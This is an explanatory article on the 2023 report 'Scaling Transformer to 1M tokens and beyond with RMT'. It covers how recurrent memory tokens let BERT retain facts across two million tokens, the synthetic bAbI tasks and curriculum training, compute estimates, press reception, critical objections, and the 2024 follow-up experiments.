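# The 2023 report "Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT"

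## Why long inputs were costly, and how recurrent memory works

*Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT* is a research report on how language models might work with very long texts. Aydar Bulatov, Yuri Kuratov and Mikhail Burtsev posted it in April 2023, and a revised version followed in 2024 with Yermek Kapushev as a fourth author. The authors used a method called the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) to add a memory to BERT, a small language model from 2018, so that it could read a text piece by piece and still answer a question about a fact from much earlier. Their longest test inputs were about two million tokens.

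Bulatov and Kuratov worked at the Neural Networks and Deep Learning Lab of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology. Kuratov also worked at AIRI, an artificial intelligence institute in Moscow. Burtsev belonged to both the lab and AIRI when the three wrote their first paper on the method in 2022, but had moved to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences by the time of the 2023 report.

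### The cost of full attention

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. Full attention, the core operation of the transformer, kept that number low. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, and most large language models have used it since.

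In each layer of a transformer, every token has three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the input, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. For a whole input at once, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

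Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all n tokens, with one token per row; d_k is the length of a key; and softmax turns each row of scores into weights. Computing QKᵀ takes a lot of computation because it is a table with n rows and n columns. The table has 262,144 entries at 512 tokens and 1,048,576 at 1,024 tokens. Doubling the input length quadruples the number of comparisons, and every layer repeats them.

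Vaswani and colleagues were translating sentences, and attention suited that task. By their count, it takes on the order of n²d operations per layer, where n is the number of tokens in the input and d is the length of the vector that represents each token. The recurrent networks it replaced take on the order of nd². Attention therefore takes fewer operations when the input is shorter than d, which was 512 in their base model. It also connects any two tokens directly, while a recurrent network passes information along one token at a time. When the input is a book, n is much larger than d, so attention takes many more operations than a recurrent network would.

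Besides comparing tokens with one another, a transformer layer processes each token separately. In *CoLT5*, Ainslie, Lei and colleagues (2023) estimate that a standard layer uses 2n²d operations for attention proper and 12nd² for the steps that treat each token separately. The two amounts are equal at n = 6d, or about 3,000 tokens when d is 512. Doubling the input little more than doubles the total well below that length, and nearly quadruples it far above. Bigger models have a bigger d, so the two amounts become equal at a longer input length. That fits Bulatov and colleagues' estimates for the OPT family of models, in which computation for the largest models grows almost linearly up to about 32,000 tokens and quadratically after that.

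*Self-attention Does Not Need $O(n^2)$ Memory* (2021) gives a way to compute exact attention without storing the whole table, but the computing time stays quadratic. Exact attention probably can't be computed fundamentally faster. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proves that it can't if the strong exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture of complexity theory, is true.

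The report cites early 2023 input limits of 512 tokens for BERT, 32,000 for GPT-4 and 64,000 for CoLT5. *BERT* (2018) says that 90% of the training steps used sequences of 128 tokens because longer ones were "disproportionately expensive". The GPT-4 figure applies to a special version of the model. Microsoft's catalogue page for *gpt-4-32k* lists 32,768 tokens for that version and 8,192 for the ordinary one. CoLT5, from Google Research, reached 64,000 by using a small routing module to pick out the tokens that seem important, so that only one sixteenth of the queries and one eighth of the keys take part in long-range attention. This makes the quadratic term about 168 times smaller, though it still grows with the square of the input length.

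A cruder way to reduce computation is to cut the input into segments of fixed length and apply full attention only within each one. The computation then grows in proportion to the number of segments. The longest input in the report had 4,096 segments of 512 positions, so running attention once over the whole text takes 4,096 × 512², or about 1.07 billion, comparisons. Full attention takes the same number for an input of 32,768 tokens. For inputs of 2,048,000 tokens, Bulatov and colleagues estimate that segmentation cuts the total number of operations by a factor of 29 in the largest OPT model and 295 in the smallest.

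If a model processes each segment in isolation, it can't use information from one segment while processing another. When a fact is in the first segment and the question about it is in the last, the model needs some way to carry the fact forward.

### From memory tokens to a recurrent memory

The carrier came from earlier work by the same lab. Burtsev, Peganov and colleagues (2020), in *Memory Transformer*, put a handful of extra trainable vectors in front of the input. These memory tokens stand for no word. They go through every layer like ordinary tokens, and attention can move information into them and out again. (Researchers in computer vision later arrived at the same device from another direction and called it registers, a parallel that *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) draws.)

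The gains were modest. On translation from German to English, 20 memory tokens raised the score of a six-layer model from 24.65 to 25.58 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Removing the memory tokens from the trained model lowered the score to 3.87, which Burtsev and colleagues took as a sign that the memory was critical. But adding ten more memory tokens to the same model lowered the score almost as much, to 7.51, so the model may simply have been sensitive to any change in the layout of its input. Memory tokens helped BERT on only six of nine measures of language understanding. In a variant where words could exchange information only through the memory, the score dropped to 11.20 with ten memory tokens and 10.41 with twenty, against 19.01 for an ordinary model of similar size. Burtsev and colleagues suspected that this was more because the variant was hard to train than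 because its memory was too narrow.

None of this allowed longer inputs, because the memory and the text still shared one window. In *Recurrent Memory Transformer* (NeurIPS 2022), Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev then cut the input into segments and passed the output values of the memory tokens from each segment to the next.

Their main point of comparison was *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019), an older model that also works in segments. It caches the hidden states of recent tokens, which are the intermediate vectors that each layer computes, and lets the next segment attend to them. This cache is large because it holds one vector per token for every layer. It also has a fixed reach. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) gives this reach as the number of layers times the length of the cache, so 16 layers and a cache of 150 tokens reach 2,400 tokens. RMT has no such built-in limit,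 and it carries over only the memory tokens.

The table compares the two on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using 16-layer models and short segments of 50 tokens. The scores are perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Model | Memory or cache size | Vectors carried over | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 | 0 | 39.05 |
| Transformer-XL | 10 | 160 | 28.98 |
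| Transformer-XL | 50 | 800 | 26.54 |
| Transformer-XL | 100 | 1,600 | 25.66 |
| RMT | 1 | 1 | 28.71 |
| RMT | 10 | 10 | 26.37 |

On ordinary prose, RMT's advantage was that it needed far fewer stored vectors to get similar scores. A single RMT memory vector did slightly better than 160 cached by Transformer-XL, and ten did slightly better than 800. Transformer-XL with a large cache still had the best score, and enlarging RMT's memory beyond ten vectors helped little. With segments of 150 tokens, Transformer-XL at its largest cache again beat the best RMT, scoring 24.12 against 24.85 (lower is better), while a model with both kinds of memory reached 23.99.

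RMT did better on tasks that required keeping exact information. In one test, models had to copy a sequence. The source and copy together always made 360 tokens, but they were divided into more and more segments. RMT copied the sequence perfectly at up to nine segments, while Transformer-XL fell to the level of a model with no memory. On quadratic equations spread over six segments, RMT got 99% right and Transformer-XL 93%. But Transformer-XL did better at five segments when the task was to look up the value for a given key.

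In 2022, the authors also showed that adding memory did not require building a new model from scratch. They added it to models that others had already trained, then fine-tuned those models to detect extremely partisan news articles. The F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, rose from 94.87 with one segment to 98.11 with four. The best earlier system in their comparison scored 96.60.

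### One step of the recurrence

The 2022 models had two groups of memory tokens, one at the start of each segment for reading and one at the end for writing. They needed both because in a GPT-style model a token can attend only to the tokens before it. BERT has no such restriction, and with BERT the report uses a single group at the start. Ten memory tokens and three of BERT's own special tokens take up 13 of the 512 positions, which leaves 499 for text. The first equation covers the work on one segment:

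$$\tilde{H}_{\tau}^{0} = [H_{\tau}^{mem} \circ H_{\tau}^{0}], \quad \bar{H}_{\tau}^{N} = \text{Transformer}(\tilde{H}_{\tau}^{0}), \quad [\bar{H}_{\tau}^{mem} \circ H_{\tau}^{N}] := \bar{H}_{\tau}^{N}$$

The subscript τ is the segment number. H with superscript 0 is the segment's token vectors before the first layer, and H with superscript *mem* is the memory vectors. The small circle joins two lists end to end, and the tilde marks the joined list. N is the number of layers, so superscript N marks the last layer's output, and a bar marks output that includes the memory. The sign := gives a name to something already computed. The model puts the memory in front of the text, runs an unmodified transformer on both, and splits the result into updated memory and updated text.

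The second equation hands the memory on:

$$H_{\tau+1}^{mem} := \bar{H}_{\tau}^{mem}, \quad \tilde{H}_{\tau+1}^{0} = [H_{\tau+1}^{mem} \circ H_{\tau+1}^{0}]$$

The updated memory of segment τ becomes the starting memory of segment τ+1, and the cycle begins again.

The report's test material includes the sentence "Daniel went back to the hallway". In an input of three segments, that sentence might be in the first and the question "Where is Daniel?" at the end of the third, with unrelated story text everywhere else. In the first segment, the memory tokens start from values fixed in training. As they pass through the layers, they attend to the words about Daniel and come out holding some encoding of him and the hallway. In the second segment, the memory goes through every layer again alongside 499 tokens of unrelated story, and its content has to remain intact. In the third segment, the memory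 and the question are in the same window. BERT's classification token, whose output is used for the answer, attends to the memory, and the model chooses among six places: bathroom, hallway, garden, office, bedroom and kitchen.

Attention maps in the report fit this account. In a harder task with two facts in four segments, the memory tokens attend strongly to the first fact, then mostly to themselves for a segment, and then to the second fact. Finally, the classification token attends to the memory.

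By the third segment, only ten vectors remain of the first, or 7,680 numbers in the base size of BERT. The program has discarded the text and its hidden states, so the model cannot return to the earlier passage, even if later text shows that it mattered. Because the hardware holds only one segment at a time, the method needs no more graphics memory for a million tokens than for a thousand. The drawback is that the model must select what to keep before it receives the question, and nothing in the input marks the sentence about Daniel as important when the model processes it.

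### How training shapes the memory

That decision comes from training, though the training data contain only texts, questions and correct answers, with no labels for what belongs in the memory. Training uses backpropagation through time, a method for recurrent networks that dates from around 1990. The program runs all the segments in order, compares the final answer with the correct one, and works out how much each of the model's weights contributed to the error. Each segment after the first receives its memory from the previous one, so the calculation can continue backwards through the memory vectors to the segment that mentions Daniel. There it adjusts the weights that wrote, or failed to write, the hallway into memory. Every segment uses the same weights, so a better way of writing or preserving a fact in one segment carries over to the others.

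Transformer-XL blocks this error signal at the border between segments. In 2022, Bulatov and colleagues tested how much the signal helps RMT, using ten memory tokens and 50-token segments on WikiText-103. Perplexity was 30.69 when they blocked the signal in RMT as well. It fell to 27.95 when the signal reached one segment back, to 26.62 with two, and to 26.25 with four. The first two segments brought most of the improvement, but the computer must keep the intermediate results of every segment that the signal crosses. With larger memories and longer chains, they ran into unstable training and ran out of graphics memory. In the 2023 report, they sent the signal through at most seven segments.

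Long texts can also be handled by retrieval from an outside database. A retrieval system stores the text in chunks and, when a question arrives, searches for chunks that seem to match it and places those in the context window. This preserves the original wording, and a new question can bring up a passage that seemed worthless when the system stored it. RMT has neither advantage, but it reads everything in order, so no search step can miss the right chunk, and it can update its memory when a later sentence changes the meaning of an earlier one. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* (2024), from the same group, reports that a small model with recurrent memory, fine-tuned for the task, answered questions about facts hidden in very long texts where retrieval failed.

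## What the April 2023 report tested and found

Every test input in the first version of the report, dated 19 April 2023, contained one or two short facts, a lot of irrelevant text, and a question at the end. Bulatov and colleagues started from bert-base-cased, a BERT model already trained on ordinary text, and gave it ten memory tokens. They trained it on inputs of up to seven segments of 499 text tokens each, or 3,493 tokens in total. Training used four to eight Nvidia 1080Ti graphics cards, a 2017 model sold mainly for video games.

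### The three tasks

The facts and questions came from bAbI, a collection of 20 kinds of toy reasoning task. According to *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack*, a program generates the tasks by simulating characters who move between locations and interact with objects. The irrelevant text, called distractor text, came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long texts. The model chose its answer from a list of six places, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

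In the *memorize* task, the fact is always at the beginning of the input, so the model has to store it immediately and then keep it. The sentence about Daniel and the hallway comes from this task. Since each input has only one such fact, the model only needs to remember the place.

*Detect and memorize* uses the same facts and questions but puts the fact in a random segment, so the model has to pick it out from the distractor text before storing it. This is easier than it sounds because the facts and the distractor text look so different, as the researchers later acknowledged.

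The *reasoning* task has two facts at random positions. In the report's example, the facts are "The hallway is east of the bathroom" and "The bedroom is west of the bathroom", the question is "What is the bathroom east of?", and the answer is the bedroom.

The second fact alone is enough to answer this question, although Bulatov and colleagues describe their questions as answerable only with all the facts. If the bedroom is west of the bathroom, the bathroom must be east of the bedroom. Putting the question last makes the task harder, because a model that reads the text once must store both facts, including their directions, until it reaches the question, and then reverse the relevant one. Guessing also works better here than in the other tasks. A model that remembered only the three place names could rule out the bathroom, because the question mentions it, and have an even chance of guessing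 correctly between the other two.

### Training on one segment, then two, then seven

"Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT" used curriculum learning, training the model on short versions of a task first and lengthening them step by step. Training began with inputs that fit into one segment. Each time the model stopped improving, training moved to inputs one segment longer, up to seven segments. The report found that a model trained on shorter inputs first needed fewer training steps to solve the longer ones perfectly.

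An appendix to the revised version reports a test without the curriculum. Bulatov and colleagues trained the model on four-segment *memorize* inputs from the start, and it did not learn the task. It did no better at other lengths.

A plausible reason is that the model had too much to learn at once. It has to write the fact into memory, preserve it, and read it out, and the only feedback is whether the final answer was right. If any step fails, getting the other two right doesn't improve the answer. The curriculum introduces these steps in stages. With one segment, the fact and the question are in the same window, so the model can learn what the question means using ordinary attention. With two segments, it has to write to memory and read from it. With three or more, it also has to preserve the fact through text that contains nothing useful.

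After the curriculum trained models on longer *reasoning* inputs, they became bad at the one-segment version, which should have been the easiest. The authors suggest that the models had stopped expecting a question in the first segment. In later work on predicting text, the authors mixed shorter inputs into each stage of the curriculum, which improved results at other lengths.

### From seven segments to 4,096

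The report tested length extrapolation, the ability to work on inputs longer than any seen in training. It evaluated models trained on one to seven segments, testing each on inputs of one to fifteen segments. Models trained on more segments extrapolated better, and those trained on five or more were nearly perfect on inputs twice as long as their training inputs.

This makes sense because a model trained on two segments can store a fact in the first and read it in the second, without preserving it through a segment of distractor text. If the stored fact would fade after one more segment, training won't correct that. A model trained on seven segments has had to preserve facts through as many as five segments in between.

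The report then tested far longer inputs, up to 4,096 segments of 499 tokens each, or 2,043,904 tokens. The report also gives a figure of 2,048,000, which matches a segment length rounded to 500. The longest test input was about 585 times as long as the longest training input.

Bulatov and colleagues described the model's accuracy at that length as "high" in their abstract but gave no number there. The results appear as curves in a chart, which the group used again in *Beyond Attention*, a paper on the same work that it submitted to a conference later in 2023. The upper part of the accuracy axis has marks at 80, 90 and 100%, so accuracy on all three tasks seems to have stayed at roughly 80% or higher, far above guessing. The group ranked *detect and memorize* as the easiest task at these lengths and *reasoning* as the hardest.

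*Memorize* was not the easiest task, which is a little surprising because the fact is always in the same place. One likely explanation is that the model has to carry the fact farther. In a *memorize* input of 4,096 segments, it must carry the fact from the first segment to the last. In *detect and memorize*, the fact can appear anywhere, so the distance is only about half as long on average.

In the longest *memorize* inputs, the model passes its memory from one segment to the next 4,095 times. If each pass had a one in a thousand chance of losing the fact, the fact would reach the end less than 2% of the time. By a rough estimate, for the model to be right 80% of the time, even with some lucky guesses, the chance of a loss has to be about one in 15,000 per pass. So the model must have learned to reproduce its memory almost exactly whenever a segment contains nothing relevant.

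That also helps explain the factor of 585. When an ordinary transformer is given a longer input than it was trained on, it has to handle positions it has never seen and compare more tokens than it did in training. This model processes at most 512 positions at a time, the same 512 in every segment, so a longer input only means repeating the same step more often. Small errors could add up over these repetitions, but on these tasks they mostly did not.

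The chart also has vertical lines labelled GPT-4 and CoLT5. Kuratov and Khamadeev explain in *Recurrent memory removed restrictions on the length of input sequences for transformers*, an article on AIRI's website, that such lines mark the maximum input lengths of other models. The chart has no accuracy scores for these two models. It shows that the small BERT model accepted about 64 times as much text as GPT-4, but not which of the two would have answered more questions correctly at a length both could handle.

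Graphics memory stayed at about 3.6 GB however long the input was. A 1080Ti has 11 GB, so even the two-million-token test would have fitted on one. The longer evaluations used an Nvidia A100, a much more powerful card with 40 GB, to save time. Reading the longest input means running BERT 4,096 times in a row, and each run has to wait for the memory passed on by the previous one.

### What the attention maps add

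The accuracy scores show that the facts reached the end of the input, but not how. To examine this, the report plots attention maps, which show how strongly each token attends to every other token, at four moments in a four-segment *reasoning* input. The maps show the patterns described earlier, which the report interprets as writing, retaining and using memory.

The model writes to and reads from memory using the same attention layers that BERT uses for ordinary text, with no separate parts for either. Bulatov and colleagues found this particularly impressive because the task loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, did not explicitly call for these operations. The loss contains no term for memory, but training still rewards the operations indirectly because the error signal passes back through the memory tokens.

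The attention maps show where attention goes but not what the memory vectors contain, so they don't show whether the model stored a whole sentence or just the name of a place. They also come from an input of four segments, well within the range of lengths used in training. For much longer inputs, the accuracy curves are the report's main evidence that the memory kept working in the same way, though in 2024 the group found a similar pattern of stable memory at 128,000 tokens.

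### How much computation the method would save

BERT is small by the standards of 2023, and "Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT" also estimates what recurrent memory could save in bigger models. The estimates use the dimensions of the OPT models, a family that Meta released in 2022, with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). The savings given earlier, a factor of 29 for the largest model and 295 for the smallest, come from these estimates. No OPT model was run with the memory.

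A rough calculation, separate from the authors' own, gives nearly the same result for the largest model. It starts from the same counts per layer as before, 12nd² operations for the steps that treat each token separately and 2n²d for attention. Dividing the total by the first amount shows how much attention adds:

$$\frac{12nd^2 + 2n^2d}{12nd^2} = 1 + \frac{n}{6d}$$

For the largest OPT model, d is 12,288. With n = 2,048,000, n/(6d) is about 27.8, so full attention brings the total computation to almost 29 times that of the separate steps alone. Attention within segments, with n = 512, adds less than 1%, so the ratio between the two methods is close to 29.

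For the smallest model, where d is only 768, the same formula gives a factor of about 400, well above the reported 295. The formula leaves out the output layer, which scores some 50,000 possible next tokens at every position. This layer adds about 45% to the separate steps in the smallest model but less than 1% in the largest, and segmentation does not reduce its computation. Including it lowers the smallest model's factor to about 285.

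These savings are relative to full attention over two million tokens, the alternative that requires the most computation. If a model the size of the largest OPT could shrink the quadratic term about 168-fold at this length, as CoLT5 does, attention would add only about 17% to the computation for the separate steps. Recurrent memory would then save little further computation, but it would still save graphics memory. According to *Beyond Attention*, CoLT5 runs out of graphics memory beyond 64,000 tokens.

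Fewer operations do not always make recurrent memory faster, because it has to process the segments in order, whereas full attention can process all the tokens of an input in parallel if the hardware is large enough. In a later test with GPT-2, a small text-generating model from 2019, the recurrent version was nevertheless faster than full attention on inputs above 4,000 tokens, and full attention ran out of memory at 8,000 on an 80 GB card. The test did not include FlashAttention, a widely used method that makes full attention faster and uses less memory.

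### What the authors claimed

The report's main claim was that BERT's "effective context length" had been increased to two million tokens. In the experiments, this meant that a fact could affect the answer to a question that came about two million tokens later. The experiments did not show that the model could use everything in between, because the only useful content in any input was one or two sentences and the question. The April version also did not test summarising a long document or writing text based on one.

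Bulatov and colleagues wrote that recurrent memory had "significant potential" to help with understanding and generating language, and with applications that process large amounts of text. Kuratov and Khamadeev later added that, according to the authors, nothing fundamental prevents even longer inputs, because computation grows only in proportion to length. That argument addresses how much computation the model needs, but not whether its memory would stay accurate on harder material.

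In its conclusion, "Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT" called the synthetic tasks a "first milestone" and left language modelling (predicting ordinary text) to future work.

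## How the report was received, and the objections to it

### Reactions in April and May 2023

Within a week of the report's release, people on Twitter were discussing it as a possible way around the context-window limit. On 24 April 2023, the software developer Hrishi Olickel (2023) posted a thread asking whether the method could "fix the token window problem" or whether there were "no free lunches". Olickel called the results "a major leap forward" for processing large codebases and collections of research papers. The investor Matt Clifford (2023) recommended the thread the same day, adding, "New important ideas emerging every day…"

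The thread was more careful than those lines suggest. Olickel explained that the architecture came from the 2022 paper and that the new part was a much larger test, on BERT. The tests had buried a few facts in unrelated prose, so Olickel left open whether the method would work on long texts that were relevant throughout. Olickel also left open whether a model could answer several questions that together drew on almost all of the input.

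In May, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka wrote three sentences about the report in Ahead of AI's *Transformers for Long Inputs and Less Training Data*, a list of 22 papers left out of Raschka's monthly newsletter. Raschka compared the report's two million tokens with the 8,192 that GPT-4 then accepted in ChatGPT, a roughly 250-fold difference. The difference is much smaller in the report's own comparison, which uses the 32,000-token version of GPT-4.

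Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, made a video of about 25 minutes called *Scaling Transformer to 1M tokens and beyond with RMT (Paper Explained)*. About a year later, a mirror site listed 57,000 plays for it.

The boldest advertising was a Meetup notice for an interview with Burtsev, *Prompting LLM's with 1M words with Dr Mikhail Burtsev*. It suggested "pasting in a whole book series to ChatGPT and asking questions", without the "loss of fidelity" that comes from searching a database or splitting the text into chunks. But RMT also splits the text into chunks, and it loses far more than a database does. At the longest test length, the BERT model's memory held one number for every 266 tokens.

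### What Burtsev told Sifted, and what Sifted added

On 1 May 2023, Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, published Tim Smith's *From 50 pages to all of Harry Potter*, an article based on an interview with Burtsev. Smith pointed out that two million tokens is more than the whole Harry Potter series, which has about 1.5 million. The model could process the series in about 3,000 segments, but it could not discuss the books afterwards, because its only possible answers were the six places.

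Burtsev compared the method to reading a book. Earlier transformers could use only the two pages in front of them, whereas recurrent memory lets a model "accumulate what was important on the previous pages" and combine it with the current ones. This is a fair picture of how the memory works, except that a reader can turn back when an earlier page proves important, and the model can't. Readers also know a good deal about what tends to matter in a story, while the BERT model learned what to keep from one kind of question at a time.

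Burtsev also expected the method to bring "better quality of reasoning and of remembering". The alternative under discussion was retrieval from an outside database, which personal assistant apps used at the time. The April report did not test the method against such a system, so it gave no evidence on which remembered better.

Burtsev's main examples of future uses were DNA sequences and financial data. The April report had no experiments on either. DNA was a reasonable candidate because a single vertebrate gene can be 10,000 to 100,000 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) long, and GENA-LM, a language model for DNA, accepted at most about 30,000. Researchers later added recurrent memory to GENA-LM and reported better results in *Recurrent memory augmentation of GENA-LM improves performance on long DNA sequence tasks*.

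Some of the article's explanations were wrong. Smith described curriculum learning as feeding text into a model "segment by segment", which is how the recurrence works; curriculum learning is the gradual lengthening of the training inputs. The mistake obscures how much special training the model needed before it could do even these simple tasks. Smith also wrote that models had until then been unable to find links between separate chunks of their training data, but Transformer-XL had carried information from one segment to the next since 2019, and Bulatov and colleagues cite several other models that did so, including the Compressive Transformer and Memformer.

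Smith ended the article by writing that people often cite limited memory as a reason why generative AI won't soon reach superhuman capabilities, and concluded that the new research "may have radically shortened that horizon". The article does not attribute this conclusion to Burtsev, and the 2023 report does not discuss superhuman AI. The researchers had shown that a small model that did not generate text could remember a place. To support Smith's conclusion, they would have needed to show that recurrent memory improved general reasoning in a large generative model.

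### How little the memory had to hold

Olickel's two open questions lead to the most important objection, which is that keeping one fact is very different from understanding two million tokens. The amount of information involved is easy to calculate. If six places are equally likely, identifying the right one takes

$$\log_2 6 \approx 2.6 \text{ bits}$$

Three bits, the answers to three yes-or-no questions, are enough to identify the place. In *memorize* and *detect and memorize*, nothing else in the input affects the correct answer.

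The *reasoning* task requires more storage, but still very little. Each fact names two different places out of six and one of four compass directions, so there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible facts. Two facts have at most 120², or 14,400, possible combinations, so storing both takes less than 14 bits. The memory's 7,680 numbers occupy about 246,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each. A neural network can't use all that space reliably, but the tasks clearly needed only a small fraction of it.

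So the experiments tested how long the memory could keep something, and hardly tested how much it could keep. Keeping a fact through thousands of updates is still an achievement, but having so little to store may have made it easier. If only six contents are possible, a network can learn six stable patterns and pull the memory back to the nearest one whenever it drifts, so that small errors disappear instead of adding up. The report does not test whether BERT did this. If it did, the result is weak evidence of how well a memory could hold hundreds of facts, because the patterns would be much closer together and easier to confuse.

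Answering questions about a novel requires that second kind of memory, because a question might concern any character or event. In the experiments, the model had learned during training what type of question it would be given.

Bulatov and colleagues accepted part of this objection in the limitations section of their 2024 version. They wrote that they had demonstrated two million tokens "only on specialized tasks" because there were no established benchmarks for language tasks of that length, and that there was no technical barrier to using the method on tasks of two million tokens or more. The lack of benchmarks is a good reason to start with artificial tasks, but it leaves open how well the method would work on ordinary ones.

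They also conceded that full attention "might still have an edge" if computing resources were unlimited and the model had to remember general-purpose information. They suggested treating full attention as an upper bound for RMT, because it can use the exact hidden states of earlier text, while RMT has only a compressed version. The bound applies to the information available to the model, so a particular full-attention model can still do worse than RMT if it has not learned to use that information well. They thought recurrence might be useful for complex step-by-step reasoning and for specialised tasks that depend heavily on memory.

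### How easy the tasks were

The facts may also have been easy to distinguish from the distractor text. The report's sample of distractor text describes someone as "a big man, broad-shouldered and still thin-waisted", whereas the facts are short sentences made from a fixed pattern of a person, an action and a place, such as "Daniel went back to the hallway". A model could learn to recognise this pattern without understanding anything about the surrounding story, and could then ignore nearly every segment.

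Bulatov and colleagues acknowledged this in the appendix to the 2024 version, calling the source of the distractor text a "noteworthy limitation". The distractor text came from a different distribution from the facts and questions, so telling the questions apart from it was "trivial" for the model. The same reasoning applies to the facts. They replied that anyone could easily replace the distractor text with something more similar. They also proposed harder questions and more control over where the facts appear.

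The distractor text is easy to replace, and the task could be much harder if the new text also described people walking between rooms. The model would have to tell Daniel's movements from everyone else's, and if Daniel later went to the kitchen, it would have to replace the hallway in its memory. The April tasks never required this, because each *memorize* or *detect and memorize* input had only one such fact. A model could do well by storing the first thing that looked like a fact and ignoring everything after it. This strategy would fail on most real stories, in which people move around and circumstances change.

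Another problem is that the printed example of the *reasoning* task tests memory for two facts, but not the ability to combine them into a conclusion that neither supports alone, because the second fact is enough to answer the question. The facts could instead be that Daniel picked up an apple and that he then went to the hallway, and the question could be where the apple is.

The 2024 version kept the original example. The example does not affect the claim about how long the memory lasted, but it shows that "reasoning" overstates what the task requires.

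### The comparison with GPT-4

The chart in the report marks GPT-4's maximum input length beside the accuracy of the BERT model, which encourages readers to compare the two models. But GPT-4 was a general-purpose model that could answer many kinds of questions without further training, while the BERT model had been trained for the exact kind of question in the test, with the facts in the same kind of sentence and the same six possible answers.

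The two lengths also measure different things. GPT-4's limit was the most text it would accept, while two million tokens was the longest input on which the researchers tested the BERT model, which could have accepted more. Recurrent networks in general have no fixed input limit. Even the LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, can process a text of any length, one token at a time, though it may retain little of the beginning. Accepting a long input is therefore not much of an achievement for a recurrent model, and the BERT result was interesting because of the model's accuracy at that length. A more useful comparison would have tested both models on the same questions at 32,000 tokens or less.

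In the report's defence, its caption compares only input sizes and says that the BERT model stored "task-specific information". The report also gives a reason why the method might apply to larger models, describing it as a "plug-and-play" wrapper that leaves the underlying transformer unchanged and is compatible with any model of that family. Olickel saw this as one of the method's main attractions.

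But a compatible model still has to learn to use the memory. Smith wrote that companies like OpenAI could use the research to let people give ChatGPT much longer prompts, but left out the large and uncertain training project this would require. In the 2024 limitations, Bulatov and colleagues noted that the curriculum substantially affected how well the model handled other lengths, and that it needed careful design, unlike the straightforward training of ordinary transformers. A curriculum for general conversation would be harder to design than one for finding Daniel, because it would need examples in which early text affects the answer in many different ways.

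The comparison soon became less favourable on length as well. Kuratov and Khamadeev, writing after the paper's publication at the AAAI-24 conference, noted that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens. Google DeepMind had also reported a one-million-token window for Gemini 1.5, a general-purpose model, and was testing it on ten million, beyond RMT's two million. Kuratov and Khamadeev argued that approaches based on standard attention were nearing their limit, so methods that need less computation would still be needed.

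### The cost of reading in order

The last objection is that RMT brings back some of the recurrence that transformers had removed, so it must process segments in order. Olickel pointed out that transformers had been a big advance over older recurrent networks partly because they could process a whole text in a single pass, which was much faster. Kuratov and Khamadeev likewise credited the removal of recurrence with a leap in the accuracy and performance of language models.

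RMT loses less parallelism than an older recurrent network would, because it processes all the tokens within a segment together. The longest input therefore takes 4,096 sequential steps instead of about two million. Larger segments would reduce the number of steps further, but each would need more attention computation. RMT can also process separate books in parallel, which helps a company serving many users but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them.

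Training is the more serious computational burden, because the error signal has to travel back through earlier segments. Bulatov and colleagues replied that this takes less computation than training with full attention, and that training on seven segments had been enough for good results on much longer inputs. They acknowledged that training still took a lot of computation, that larger models would need more, and that some tasks might require training on more than seven segments.

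They suggested three ways to reduce the resources needed for training. Gradient checkpointing saves graphics memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed, but it takes extra time. Parameter-efficient training adjusts only a small share of the model's weights. Truncated backpropagation sends the error signal back through only the most recent segments.

Truncating the training signal makes it harder for the model to learn to connect distant parts of a text. If a fact is in the first segment and the question is in the seventh, a signal that goes back only two segments never reaches the point where the model should have stored the fact. That example can teach the model to read its memory, but not what to store there at the start. The model would have to learn what to store from shorter examples, then apply that to texts where the same kind of information matters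 much later. This worked for sentences about Daniel, which look the same in short and long inputs, but it is less likely to work for a detail in a novel that seems unimportant until several chapters later.

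## The revised paper and later work on recurrent memory, 2024 to 2026

The revised paper, *Beyond Attention*, appeared in March 2024 in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. It added experiments on ordinary text, which the April report had left to future work. These experiments used scientific papers and mathematical proofs, with no sentences inserted for the model to find.

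### Predicting papers and proofs

For the scientific papers, Bulatov and colleagues gave GPT-2 two memory tokens. The model read several segments of a paper in order and then predicted the text of the next one, and only its errors there counted. Its perplexity was lower than that of an ordinary GPT-2 trained for the same number of steps, and it fell further as the model read more segments beforehand, so even two memory vectors can carry useful information about real prose.

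The memory helped at the start of a segment, where an ordinary GPT-2 predicts badly because it has no earlier words to go on. But it carried less information than the text itself. Giving GPT-2 the exact preceding text, either 128 or 768 tokens of it, improved predictions more than the memory did, though it took more computation.

The proofs were in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Each input contained a theorem, then a shuffled list of lemmas (results already proved), then a proof written by a person. Some lemmas were relevant to the proof and others were padding. To benefit from the list, the model had to recognise a relevant lemma, remember its name and use it later. In one respect this is easier than the 2023 tasks, because the theorem comes first and gives the model a hint about what to look for.

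Here the researchers gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, ten memory tokens and segments of 2,028 tokens. The model with memory had lower perplexity than the same model without it, which had trained on only the theorem and proof. But training on four or more segments did not improve predictions for longer inputs.

Bulatov and colleagues suspected that the model had mostly learned to use its memory more locally, remembering the first part of a lemma cut by a segment border to help predict the rest. That explanation fits the training, which counted errors over the whole input. Remembering the start of a cut lemma could reduce errors at any border, while remembering the right lemma reduced them only in the proof. The researchers thought that choosing more carefully which errors to count, and using better data, would help.

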